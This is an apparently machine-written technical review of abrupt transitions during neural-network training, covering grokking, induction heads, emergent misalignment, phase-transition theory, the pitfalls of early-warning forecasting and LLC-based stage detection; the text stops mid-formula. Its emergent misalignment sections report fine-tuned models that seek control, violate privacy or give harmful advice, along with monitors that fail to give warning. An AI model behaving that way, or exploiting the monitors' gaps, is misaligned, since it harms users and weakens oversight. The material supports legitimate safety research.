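# Detecting Training Transitions After the Fact and Forecasting Them in Advance

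## Abrupt changes in training and the physical terms used for them

A neural network acquires its abilities during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters (the weights) until its outputs fit a set of examples. Most of the improvement is gradual, but sometimes the network's behaviour or internal structure changes quickly compared with the training before and after. Such a change is a *training transition*. Researchers want to find these transitions in the record of a finished run to learn when and how an ability formed. They would also like some warning during a run, because unwanted behaviours can appear as abruptly as useful ones.

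The *loss* measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples, and training lowers it. A *training step* is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some step. The *random seed* determines the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Weight decay* pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which penalises solutions that need large weights. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct answers on examples that the network never trained on.

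### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described networks that memorise their training set and generalise much later. The researchers trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network saw half the entries of the table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint about order or size. The network answered nearly all the training entries correctly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out entries until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

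Those figures come from a run in which Power and colleagues switched off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay helped more than most other interventions and more than halved the data the network needed. When the network learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together. On some operations the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table in the training set. Training accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for forecasting grokking, because it is near perfect both in a run that will grok and in one that will only ever memorise.

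*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the delay in grokking to a mismatch between the training and test loss curves. The training loss is L-shaped and the test loss is U-shaped when plotted against the overall size of the weights, so a network can fit its training data at a weight size where it still generalises badly. Liu et al. used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. The delay therefore depends heavily on the training setup.

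### Induction heads

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token just before it. The induction head finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. A standard transformer with a single layer cannot form this two-part circuit.

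Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer, by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the bump.

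Because coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, Olsson and colleagues also altered the attention mechanism so that a single head could use the previous token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of the ability. The evidence is weaker for large models, where they had only 15 points in time and did not disable the heads. They acknowledged that some other change, such as the network becoming able to combine its layers, might produce both the heads and the ability.

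Smaller experiments show the plateau more clearly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer trained on a synthetic labelling task stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as the induction circuit formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified version mathematically. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of all possible weights, and observed that only three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. They also found that, in this setting, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

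### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code or risky financial advice, produces bad behaviour far outside that subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a simpler failure in which fine-tuning only makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The misbehaviour also varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

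In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. At every 25th checkpoint they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had a second language model score the replies from 0 to 100. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned replies spiked soon after training on risky advice began, then fell sharply after about 40 examples of sound advice. This rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the sound answers to the risky ones in length.

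Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal event behind the spike. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights turns sharply. Rao and colleagues computed the same kind of measure and found a peak near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not line up with the behaviour and did not recur in later phases. Their study covers one model and mostly one dataset, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the behaviour as robust across model families and sizes. Both results can be right, because narrow fine-tuning may reliably produce broad misbehaviour without any sharp internal change at a definite step.

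### Control parameters, order parameters and free energy

Many researchers describe such changes as phase transitions, a term from physics. When water boils at ordinary pressure, a small rise in temperature turns a dense liquid into a thin vapour. Temperature is the *control parameter*, the quantity that drives the system through the transition as it changes. Density is the *order parameter*, a quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' magnetic moments point the same way.

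Physicists explain transitions with the *free energy*, F = U − TS, where U is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy (roughly, how many microscopic arrangements fit a given state). A system held at a fixed temperature settles where F is lowest. If one plots F against the order parameter, the stable states are basins in the curve. For a magnet with magnetisation m, a standard approximation near the critical temperature T_c is

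F(m) = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴ − hm,

where a and b are positive constants and h is an external magnetic field.

We first consider cooling the magnet at h = 0. Above T_c there is one basin, at m = 0, with curvature 2a(T − T_c). The basin flattens as T falls, and its curvature reaches zero at T_c. Below T_c it splits into two, at m = ±√(a(T_c − T)/2b), and the magnetisation grows continuously from zero. This is a *second-order* transition. Near the transition, fluctuations become very large, and the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances because a flat basin pulls it back only weakly (critical slowing down).

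A magnet below T_c has two basins. Slowly reversing the field makes the higher basin the lower one, and the magnetisation jumps to it. This is a *first-order* transition, as is the boiling of water. The system can stay in the old basin after the other has become lower, just as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. The distinction matters for forecasting because a second-order transition changes the shape of the current basin before anything else happens, whereas in a first-order transition the current basin may still be steep when the system leaves it.

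Some theorists classify grokking as a first-order transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises a calculation by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel for a two-layer network. In that calculation, an effective free energy has one minimum for memorising and another for generalising, and the two exchange stability. Such a calculation applies only to the network it assumes, so it does not settle which class the formation of an induction head belongs to, let alone emergent misalignment.

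### Where the analogy is loose

In a physics experiment, a researcher sets the temperature, waits for the system to settle and then measures it. In a training run, the number of steps usually stands in for temperature, but it is a measure of time and keeps increasing as the network trains. A network that groks under constant settings therefore resembles supercooled water that eventually freezes more than water being slowly heated. Hong and Hong mention learning rate and model size as other candidates. Researchers can set these directly, as they would temperature, but studying the effect of varying them requires comparing many runs.

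The free energy also describes a system in equilibrium, but training is rarely near equilibrium. Hong and Hong cite a review by Bahri and colleagues, who for this reason treat "phase transition" in deep learning as a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. The free energy also summarises a population of possible states, whereas a single training run follows one path through the space of weights.

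Another difficulty is that a phase transition, strictly speaking, is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. A glass of water has so many molecules that the difference is invisible, but a network of 400,000 parameters trained on a table of a few thousand entries is too small for the difference to be ignored. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that grokking experiments usually have no built-in infinite-size limit. Researchers can instead train a series of wider networks, or use more data, and check whether the change becomes sharper.

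The order parameter is the hardest term to carry over from physics to neural networks. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) lists corresponding terms in the two fields. It matches the energy of a magnet to the loss and the couplings between the magnet's atoms to the weights, but it puts a question mark in place of a neural-network equivalent for "order parameter".

As a working substitute, Zhao defines an order parameter as any scalar statistic of the network that is small in one regime and large in the other. For example, it might be close to 0 while the network memorises and close to 1 once it follows the rule. An order parameter is most convincing when it differs from the metric whose jump one wants to explain, because if only held-out accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the test.

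Modular addition has a good candidate for an early signal of the transition. A network can represent each number as an angle on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles, which works for every entry in the table. A score for how closely the internal representations match these circular patterns starts to rise before held-out accuracy does. A comparable measure for induction heads is how strongly a head attends, in a random sequence that repeats, to the token that should come next. But in both cases researchers knew what structure to look for. For emergent misalignment, the measure that Rao and colleagues tried did not provide an early signal.

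### Jumps that come from the metric

An apparent jump can also come from how performance is measured. Suppose a hidden score s rises smoothly during training and a test reports 1 when s is at least some threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1, although nothing inside the network has changed abruptly. Zhao describes a classifier whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy can remain zero throughout if some wrong answer always stays slightly more probable. Tests that require a long answer to be entirely correct exaggerate the effect. If an answer has ten symbols and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per symbol from 80 to 95 per cent increases the share of perfect answers from 11 to 60 per cent.

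Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow larger. According to Hong and Hong, the three replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. They were writing about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. Hong and Hong's own experiment is a partial answer to the argument. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a break in its word statistics that the loss curve did not show. However, some of those statistics are also pass-or-fail scores, because they count generated words as correct or incorrect.

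This worry applies especially to emergent misalignment because, as Rao and colleagues point out, alignment has no smooth and calibrated measure. Their cut-off is 30, so a reply whose score slips from 31 to 29 changes category. Averaging over 400 replies softens the effect, but if the scores drift down together, the misaligned share can still rise sharply within a few checkpoints.

The definition of the event therefore depends partly on the choice of metric. Zhao measures the delay in grokking as the ratio of the step at which held-out accuracy first reaches a chosen threshold to the step at which training accuracy does, and warns that moving the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent can change the result. Moving the threshold also changes the time of the event, and so how early any warning appears to be. A method that tracks the smooth score s will seem to predict the jump in the thresholded test,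 when it has only measured the same gradual change more finely.

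## Detecting after the run, detecting during it, and forecasting

How early a warning seems depends as much on which data the method uses as on how the event is defined. A method that uses the whole record of a finished run can date a transition precisely and still be useless for predicting one.

### Which data each task may use

In *retrospective detection*, a researcher can use the whole record of a training run, including everything after step t, to judge whether a transition happened at t. In *online detection*, she can use only the record up to t to declare that a transition has begun or has happened. In *forecasting*, she predicts a transition that has not yet happened, using only the record from before it.

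*The Ignition Index* (2026) is a typical example of detecting a transition after the run. The researchers used 19 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they measured how sharply the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the network's internal activity rises from layer to layer. They then ran a change-point algorithm, which divides a series into segments whose values are as similar as possible, with a penalty for each extra cut. It placed a boundary at step 256, where the average of the measure rose from about 40 to 66. Checkpoints from much later in training helped to fix that boundary because they set the level of the second segment. The researchers also required at least three checkpoints per segment, so even if they had run the algorithm during training, it could not have found the boundary until step 1,000.

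A forecast needs a different design. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. A coloured pixel in the corner of every training image indicated the correct answer. Networks that come to rely on the pixel do badly on clean images, often only after a long period in which accuracy with and without the pixel moves together. Monin dated the event at the first step where the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, provided that the gap also exceeded five points in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. The predictor, a logistic regression, used nine quantities from the latest 100 steps, such as the loss, the size of the weights and the network's confidence, to estimate the probability that the event would come within the next 200 steps. Monin used later data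 to date the event, which is legitimate because the predictor had no access to them.

The same distinction applies to the text that a finished model generates. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. Monitors for such failures are commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A rule that checked only whether a response had hit the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could not give any advance warning. De Negri and colleagues also trained classifiers on each layer of one model. The AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer's classifier flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the repetition as the worst layer's did. A monitor's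 accuracy at separating good outcomes from bad ones is therefore a very poor guide to how early it responds.

### Four claims a forecast can make

Researchers can forecast that something will change, whether a given change will happen, when it will happen, or what will change. Each kind of forecast needs its own test.

The claim that *something* will change is the easiest to make and also the easiest to mistakenly count as confirmed. Training runs are full of small changes, so a researcher who looks for one after the alarm will nearly always find it. She has to write down beforehand which changes count and how soon after the alarm they must come.

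To test forecasts of whether a change will occur, a researcher needs some runs in which it never does. If every test run groks, a method that always predicts grokking will always be right. Monin's predictor forecasts whether a change will occur, but only for one named change and only 200 steps ahead.

A forecast of when an event will happen should come with an interval. The interval should be judged by its width as well as by how often it contains the event, because an interval that covers the whole run contains any event that happens during it. These forecasts are also often conditional, meaning that they predict the time of the event assuming that it will happen.

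Testing the claim about *what* will change requires an experiment in which several kinds of transition can occur. If only one kind occurs in the test runs, every correct alarm is automatically correct about the kind, so the experiment does not test the claim.

### How hindsight gets into a forecast

A method can process a run strictly in order and still depend on knowing how the run ended, often because of its thresholds. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first defined an event as the moment a measure reached half of its maximum in that run. Nobody knows the maximum until the run is over, and in one series of public checkpoints a single outlier late in training spoiled the definition. Howe replaced it with the same fixed values for every run.

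Alarm thresholds have the same problem. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied a monitor they had calibrated on smaller models to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. With the threshold they had fixed in advance, the monitor missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. When they used the known labels to find the best threshold, it missed 38 per cent and produced no false positives. They present the second result as a diagnosis, not a deployable rule, but a reader who saw only that result would think much better of the monitor.

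Leakage from smoothing is harder to notice. Suppose a quantity is 0 until step 1,000 and 1 from then on, and a researcher smooths it by averaging over the 100 steps on either side of each point. The smoothed curve begins to rise at step 900, 100 steps before the event, because the average includes data from after the event. An average over the preceding 200 steps begins to rise only at step 1,000 and reaches one half at about step 1,100. Dividing a curve by its mean over the whole run, or extracting its main directions of variation from all checkpoints at once, also lets later data affect earlier points. Monin avoided this by computing the scaling of every input on a separate set of runs.

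A window that ends at the event causes a related error. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, looked for warning signs before ice formed on South Korean roads. The trend in the variance of surface friction separated icing from ordinary times with an AUROC of 0.679 when the window ended as the ice formed. When they ended the window 12 hours earlier, the AUROC fell to 0.543, close to guessing.

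Researchers may also choose a measure because they already know about the transition. If someone tries 20 worthless measures, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of rising before the transition, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Knowing about the transition can also affect the choice of measures based on real understanding. Researchers may fairly use the score for circular patterns on new runs of modular addition, but its success there isn't evidence that they could have found such a measure in time for an unfamiliar task.

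### Studying only the runs that changed

Hindsight also affects which runs researchers choose to study. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes this problem in ecology, where researchers often test warning signals on past collapses. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by showing that the evidence would be unlikely if the accused were innocent, then concluding that the accused is unlikely to be innocent. A forecaster makes the same mistake by showing that a signal usually precedes a collapse, then concluding that a collapse usually follows the signal.

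Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that could collapse purely by chance, with no loss of stability beforehand. Among the populations that did collapse, variance and autocorrelation (the similarity of each measurement to the one before it) tended to rise before the collapse. These rises are the standard signs of critical slowing down, which did not occur in the simulation. Drake was more hopeful about the result and suggested that the pattern might be used to predict chance collapses.

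Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a system that has nowhere to collapse to. Its state X follows

dX = −αX dt + σ dB,

where the first term pulls X back towards zero and the second adds random noise of strength σ. They simulated the system many times, kept the runs in which X happened to wander as far as −4, and found the same bias towards rising variance and autocorrelation. The explanation lies in two time scales. The wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), but the excursion itself takes a time that grows only as log(L/σ). A path that gets so far so quickly has to take most of its steps in one direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and it ends far outside its usual range, which raises the variance. The pattern is thus part of the excursion and says nothing about a collapse to come.

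Training is also noisy, so the same lesson applies. If some measure rose before grokking in each of ten runs that grokked, we still wouldn't know how many runs with the same rise never grok. That number can be large. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always produce warning signals but never have a critical transition.

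The remedy is to also measure the signal at times when nothing happened. Yi and Seo compared 2,427 onsets of icing with control times at which no ice formed. The trends in variance and autocorrelation of the road's surface state before icing gave AUROCs of 0.488 and 0.513, so they predicted icing no better than chance. Because a null result can also come from an insensitive method, Yi and Seo ran the same procedure on artificial data in which recovery did slow down. It detected a moderate slowing, with AUROCs of 0.618 and 0.636, but not a very weak one. Studies of training transitions should include both control times and a test on artificial data that contain the signal.

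### A protocol for scoring

Howe proposes a protocol that blocks most of these routes. The event is the first time a run crosses an absolute criterion. The forecaster reads the record as it grows and may raise one alarm per run. The lead time is the event time minus the alarm time. An alarm after the event scores zero, and a run that changes without an alarm counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of never-changing runs in which the forecaster raises an alarm, and Howe accepts only rules that keep it at or below 5 per cent on the tuning runs. Lead time is only informative with such a cap, because a forecaster that raises an alarm at the first step of every run would otherwise have the longest lead time.

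Where to put the cap depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed event. Boettiger and Hastings, in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), recommend plotting the share of events caught against the rate of false alarms across the full range of thresholds. They found that reliable warning can be difficult with summary statistics such as variance, even under favourable assumptions.

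Howe also requires at least five never-changing runs on each side of every split between tuning and testing, and adopted this rule after a fit that relied on a single such run proved meaningless. Five is still very few, because a forecaster that raises no alarm in all five independent runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 such runs, all without an alarm. Few training studies have that many, so most claims of a low false-alarm rate are weaker than they look.

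Studies should report lead time alongside a measure of how well the forecaster ranks runs by when the change occurs. A rule can rank runs perfectly just by detecting each change as it happens. In Howe's language-model runs, a threshold on the loss ranked them as well as an internal precursor did, but with 50 steps of lead time instead of 975. It also helps to compare the forecaster with a trivial one. Monin trained a predictor on the step number alone, in case the networks tended to fail around a certain step, and it could not tell windows near the event from earlier ones. De Negri and colleagues used random alarms with the same false-alarm budget as their monitors. If failures tend to start late, random alarms precede them fairly often, so a monitor shows skill only if it does so more often than random alarms do.

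The last requirement is to fix the rule before testing it on new runs. Howe fixes every constant, then trains new networks and scores them once. Howe is the sole author and recorded what was fixed, and when, in a personal public repository rather than an independent registry, so the results would be more convincing if another group repeated them.

Fresh runs are necessary because healthy runs differ more than one might expect. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) set an alarm for degradation in a small language model using two random seeds and tested it on a third. Even though the alarm required a deviation of 12 to 20 standard deviations, it went off on the healthy version of the held-out run in all three arrangements of the seeds. The researchers had measured the noise within each seed, but the differences between seeds were larger. The alarm also gave no useful lead over the loss on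 held-out text.

### Three kinds of run in which the change never comes

A false alarm is a warning in a run where the transition never comes. Howe distinguishes three kinds of such runs, and the differences between them affect the score.

Some runs are *out of budget*, meaning that training stopped before a transition that was on its way. Power and colleagues' network began to generalise only at about 100,000 steps, so anyone who stopped it at 50,000 would have thought it would only ever memorise. An alarm in such a run may well be correct, and counting it as false penalises the forecaster because training ended too early. Monin handled the same problem by excluding the last 200 steps of every run that had not failed, since nobody could know whether a failure would have followed.

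Other runs are *structurally blocked*, meaning the network has learned the wrong internal structure and will not reach the ability however long it trains. These runs are hard to tell from successful ones because the network can still make visible progress.

In *deliberately blocked* runs, the researcher makes the ability impossible from the start, so the change is certain not to come. To block induction heads, Howe trained some networks on text without repetition, where copying an earlier pattern brings no benefit, and others with a single layer, which cannot hold the two-part circuit. This test may be too easy, because if the block also removes the warning signal, the absence of an alarm shows only that the forecaster stays silent when there is no signal. Blocked runs are informative when the signal has some other reason to appear. Howe built a language with that property, and the simplest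 version of the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

### When most alarms are wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly wrong alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that a change is near in 2 per cent of the windows of a training record, where a window is a short stretch on which the detector gives one verdict. The detector catches 90 per cent of these windows and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 windows:

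| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Change is near | 200 | 180 |
| Change is not near | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27 per cent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to lower its false-alarm rate to about 1.8 per cent without missing any more changes.

Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative windows, as many studies do, hides this effect. Monin reports accuracies of 71 to 74 per cent on such sets. If the error rate were the same for both kinds of window and 2 per cent of windows were positive, an accuracy of 74 per cent would mean that about one alarm in 18 was right. Monin's data suggest that the error rates differ, because the full predictor flagged only 3 per cent of the windows in runs that never failed. The false-alarm rate has to be checked separately, because a simpler version that used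 the latest values without their recent history had a balanced accuracy only about ten points lower, at 61 to 63 per cent, but flagged 75 to 82 per cent of the windows in runs that never failed.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a run has 50 independent windows, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Real windows overlap, so their false alarms tend to cluster and the true chance is lower, but the per-window rate is still a poor guide to how often someone will stop a healthy run. Howe uses a more direct measure, the share of healthy runs with any alarm.

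### A monitor that detects without warning

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor for emergent misalignment that is excellent at detection but provides almost no warning. They fine-tuned four open language models of seven to nine billion parameters and tracked their internal activity along seven directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they instructed the original model to show the trait and to do the opposite, and took the difference in its average activity. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction since fine-tuning began. A random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) used these seven measurements to estimate the current share of misaligned replies.

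Nghiem and colleagues fitted this predictor on four datasets and tested it on three others. The test covered four models, each trained on the three datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs. Checkpoints every ten steps gave 468 in all. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the model's scorable replies to 72 questions were misaligned, a threshold chosen on the calibration data. The predictor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A predictor based on training loss missed 102 of the dangerous ones.

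The monitor was much less impressive at giving advance warning. The model crossed the 6 per cent line in 24 of the 36 runs. The alarm came before the crossing in 4 of these, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues correctly report that the monitor fired at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 runs, but in 16 of those 20 it gave no notice. They recommend it as a lightweight screen that developers can use to decide when to run the more resource-intensive behavioural test. Small leads would be hard to establish anyway. With 72 questions, the classification changes from safe to dangerous when bad replies rise from four to five, so a single answer can move the crossing by a checkpoint.

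All five "false positives" occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. They count as detection errors because the score measured whether each checkpoint was dangerous at that moment, but in forecasting they amount to four successful early warnings. One alarm came 20 steps early and flagged two safe checkpoints, and the other three came 10 steps early and flagged one each. All four runs used risky financial advice, three with a Llama model and one with a Qwen model.

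The monitor raised no alarms in 12 safe runs, which is encouraging but limited evidence because all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which barely changed the models. Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test with pairs of good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the good answers moved the Llama model's activity 72 per cent as far as training on the bad ones did. The monitor still flagged only 0.9 per cent of the safe checkpoints across all the models.

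The predictor had no lead because Nghiem and colleagues trained it to estimate the share of misaligned replies at the same checkpoint. Even a perfect estimate of the present share would have a lead of zero. Monin instead trained on whether the event would come within the next 200 steps, and De Negri and colleagues labelled the 256 tokens before a failure as positive. Developers who want a warning of emergent misalignment could retrain the predictor on the later share of misaligned replies, but they would have to measure its false alarms again, because predicting a rise ten or twenty steps ahead is harder than recognising one that has already happened.

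## How stage boundaries are found in a finished run

Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor around one named behaviour, but someone studying a finished run often wants to divide it into stages without deciding in advance what to look for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds stages using the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), a measure of how freely the weights can vary near a checkpoint without raising the loss. Hidden Markov models group checkpoints by general statistics, such as the size of the weights. Neither method needs a test for a particular ability, so either could reveal a change that nobody expected. But both rely on the record of the finished run more than is apparent from their plots.

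### The local learning coefficient

Near a trained network, some changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. The more such changes there are, the more *degenerate* the loss landscape is at that point. The LLC, written λ, measures degeneracy through volume. Take a minimum w* of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

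V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings are almost as good as w* itself.

Suppose a network has only two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so the LLC, written λ, is 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the area grows as √ε, and λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10. In sums like these, each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic direction contributes 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A network with d weights and no degeneracy has λ = d/2, which is why researchers also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, a kind of effective parameter count.

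The LLC does not measure steepness. The valley 100w₁² + 100w₂² is much narrower than w₁² + w₂², but both have an LLC of 1. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin, although other researchers often describe it that way.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute such a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator devised by Lau and colleagues, which samples weights near the checkpoint and measures how much worse they are on average:

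λ̂(w*) = nβ [ E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*) ].

Here ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples and β is an inverse temperature. E stands for the average over random weights w, which the sampler draws with probability proportional to

exp( −nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

The first term in the exponent makes low-loss weights more likely to be sampled, and the second, whose strength is γ, keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler easily finds other low-loss weights, so the average excess loss and the estimate are both small. The formula gives the right answer in simple cases. For a single weight with loss w², and ignoring the γ term, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the value that the volume definition assigns to one quadratic direction.

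To draw the samples, the method starts a chain at the checkpoint's weights. Each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. For their main language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint. This took about 200 hours on one A100 processor, although the network had only about 3 million parameters. They later processed further runs with fewer chains, in about two hours each on Google's TPU chips.

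The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler might therefore move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training as long as γ was large enough, but they consider why this works an open problem. The LLC curve of a training run is thus better treated as an empirical signal that the theory suggested than as a measurement of the quantity it defines.

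### From the curve to the boundaries

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint gives a jagged curve. Hoogland and colleagues smooth it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a curve to noisy points by assuming that neighbouring points have similar values. They then compute the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

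The procedure places a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve has a plateau, meaning a slope of zero. The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, so those boundaries are easy to find. If the LLC rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may only come close to zero. The procedure then accepts a checkpoint if the size of its slope is below a small tolerance and smaller than at the checkpoints on either side.

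For a given smooth curve, the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time affects only these near-zero cases. The slope in logarithmic time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same places. But the same slope per step is 100 times steeper in logarithmic time at step 100,000 than at step 1,000, so a pause late in training has to be much flatter per step to fall within the tolerance.

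Stage boundaries mark pauses in the network's development. Training transitions happen between the boundaries, not at them, although a boundary may come just before or just after a transition.

### Ten stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two networks. The language model had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token in ordinary text. The regression model had about 50,000 parameters. It was given a series of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. The rule differed from one series to the next. The method found five stages in each network. The researchers then measured many aspects of the networks' behaviour and structure to see what changed in each stage.

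| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, while the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |
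| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the earlier examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It became worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, while the LLC fell |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse continued and spread to earlier layers, while the LLC fell further |
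| LR5 | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

Dividing the run into stages reveals changes that are hard to see in the loss curve, which clearly shows only two of the four boundaries in the regression model and none of those in the language model. The induction circuit also began to form earlier than its sudden appearance suggests. The heads that later made up the circuit had already begun to read each other's output in LM2, before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any change in the model's predictions or in those heads' attention patterns.

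Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds for each network. All five regression model runs had the same five stages at similar times. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language model run, but the method split the last stage further in three of the five. The LLC estimates were noisy late in training, and they draw no conclusion from these extra boundaries.

### Why one solution gives way to another

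The expectation that a run has such stages comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions. The theory concerns Bayesian inference. Instead of training one network, Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy of the neighbourhood of a solution after n examples:

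F ≈ nℓ + λ log n,

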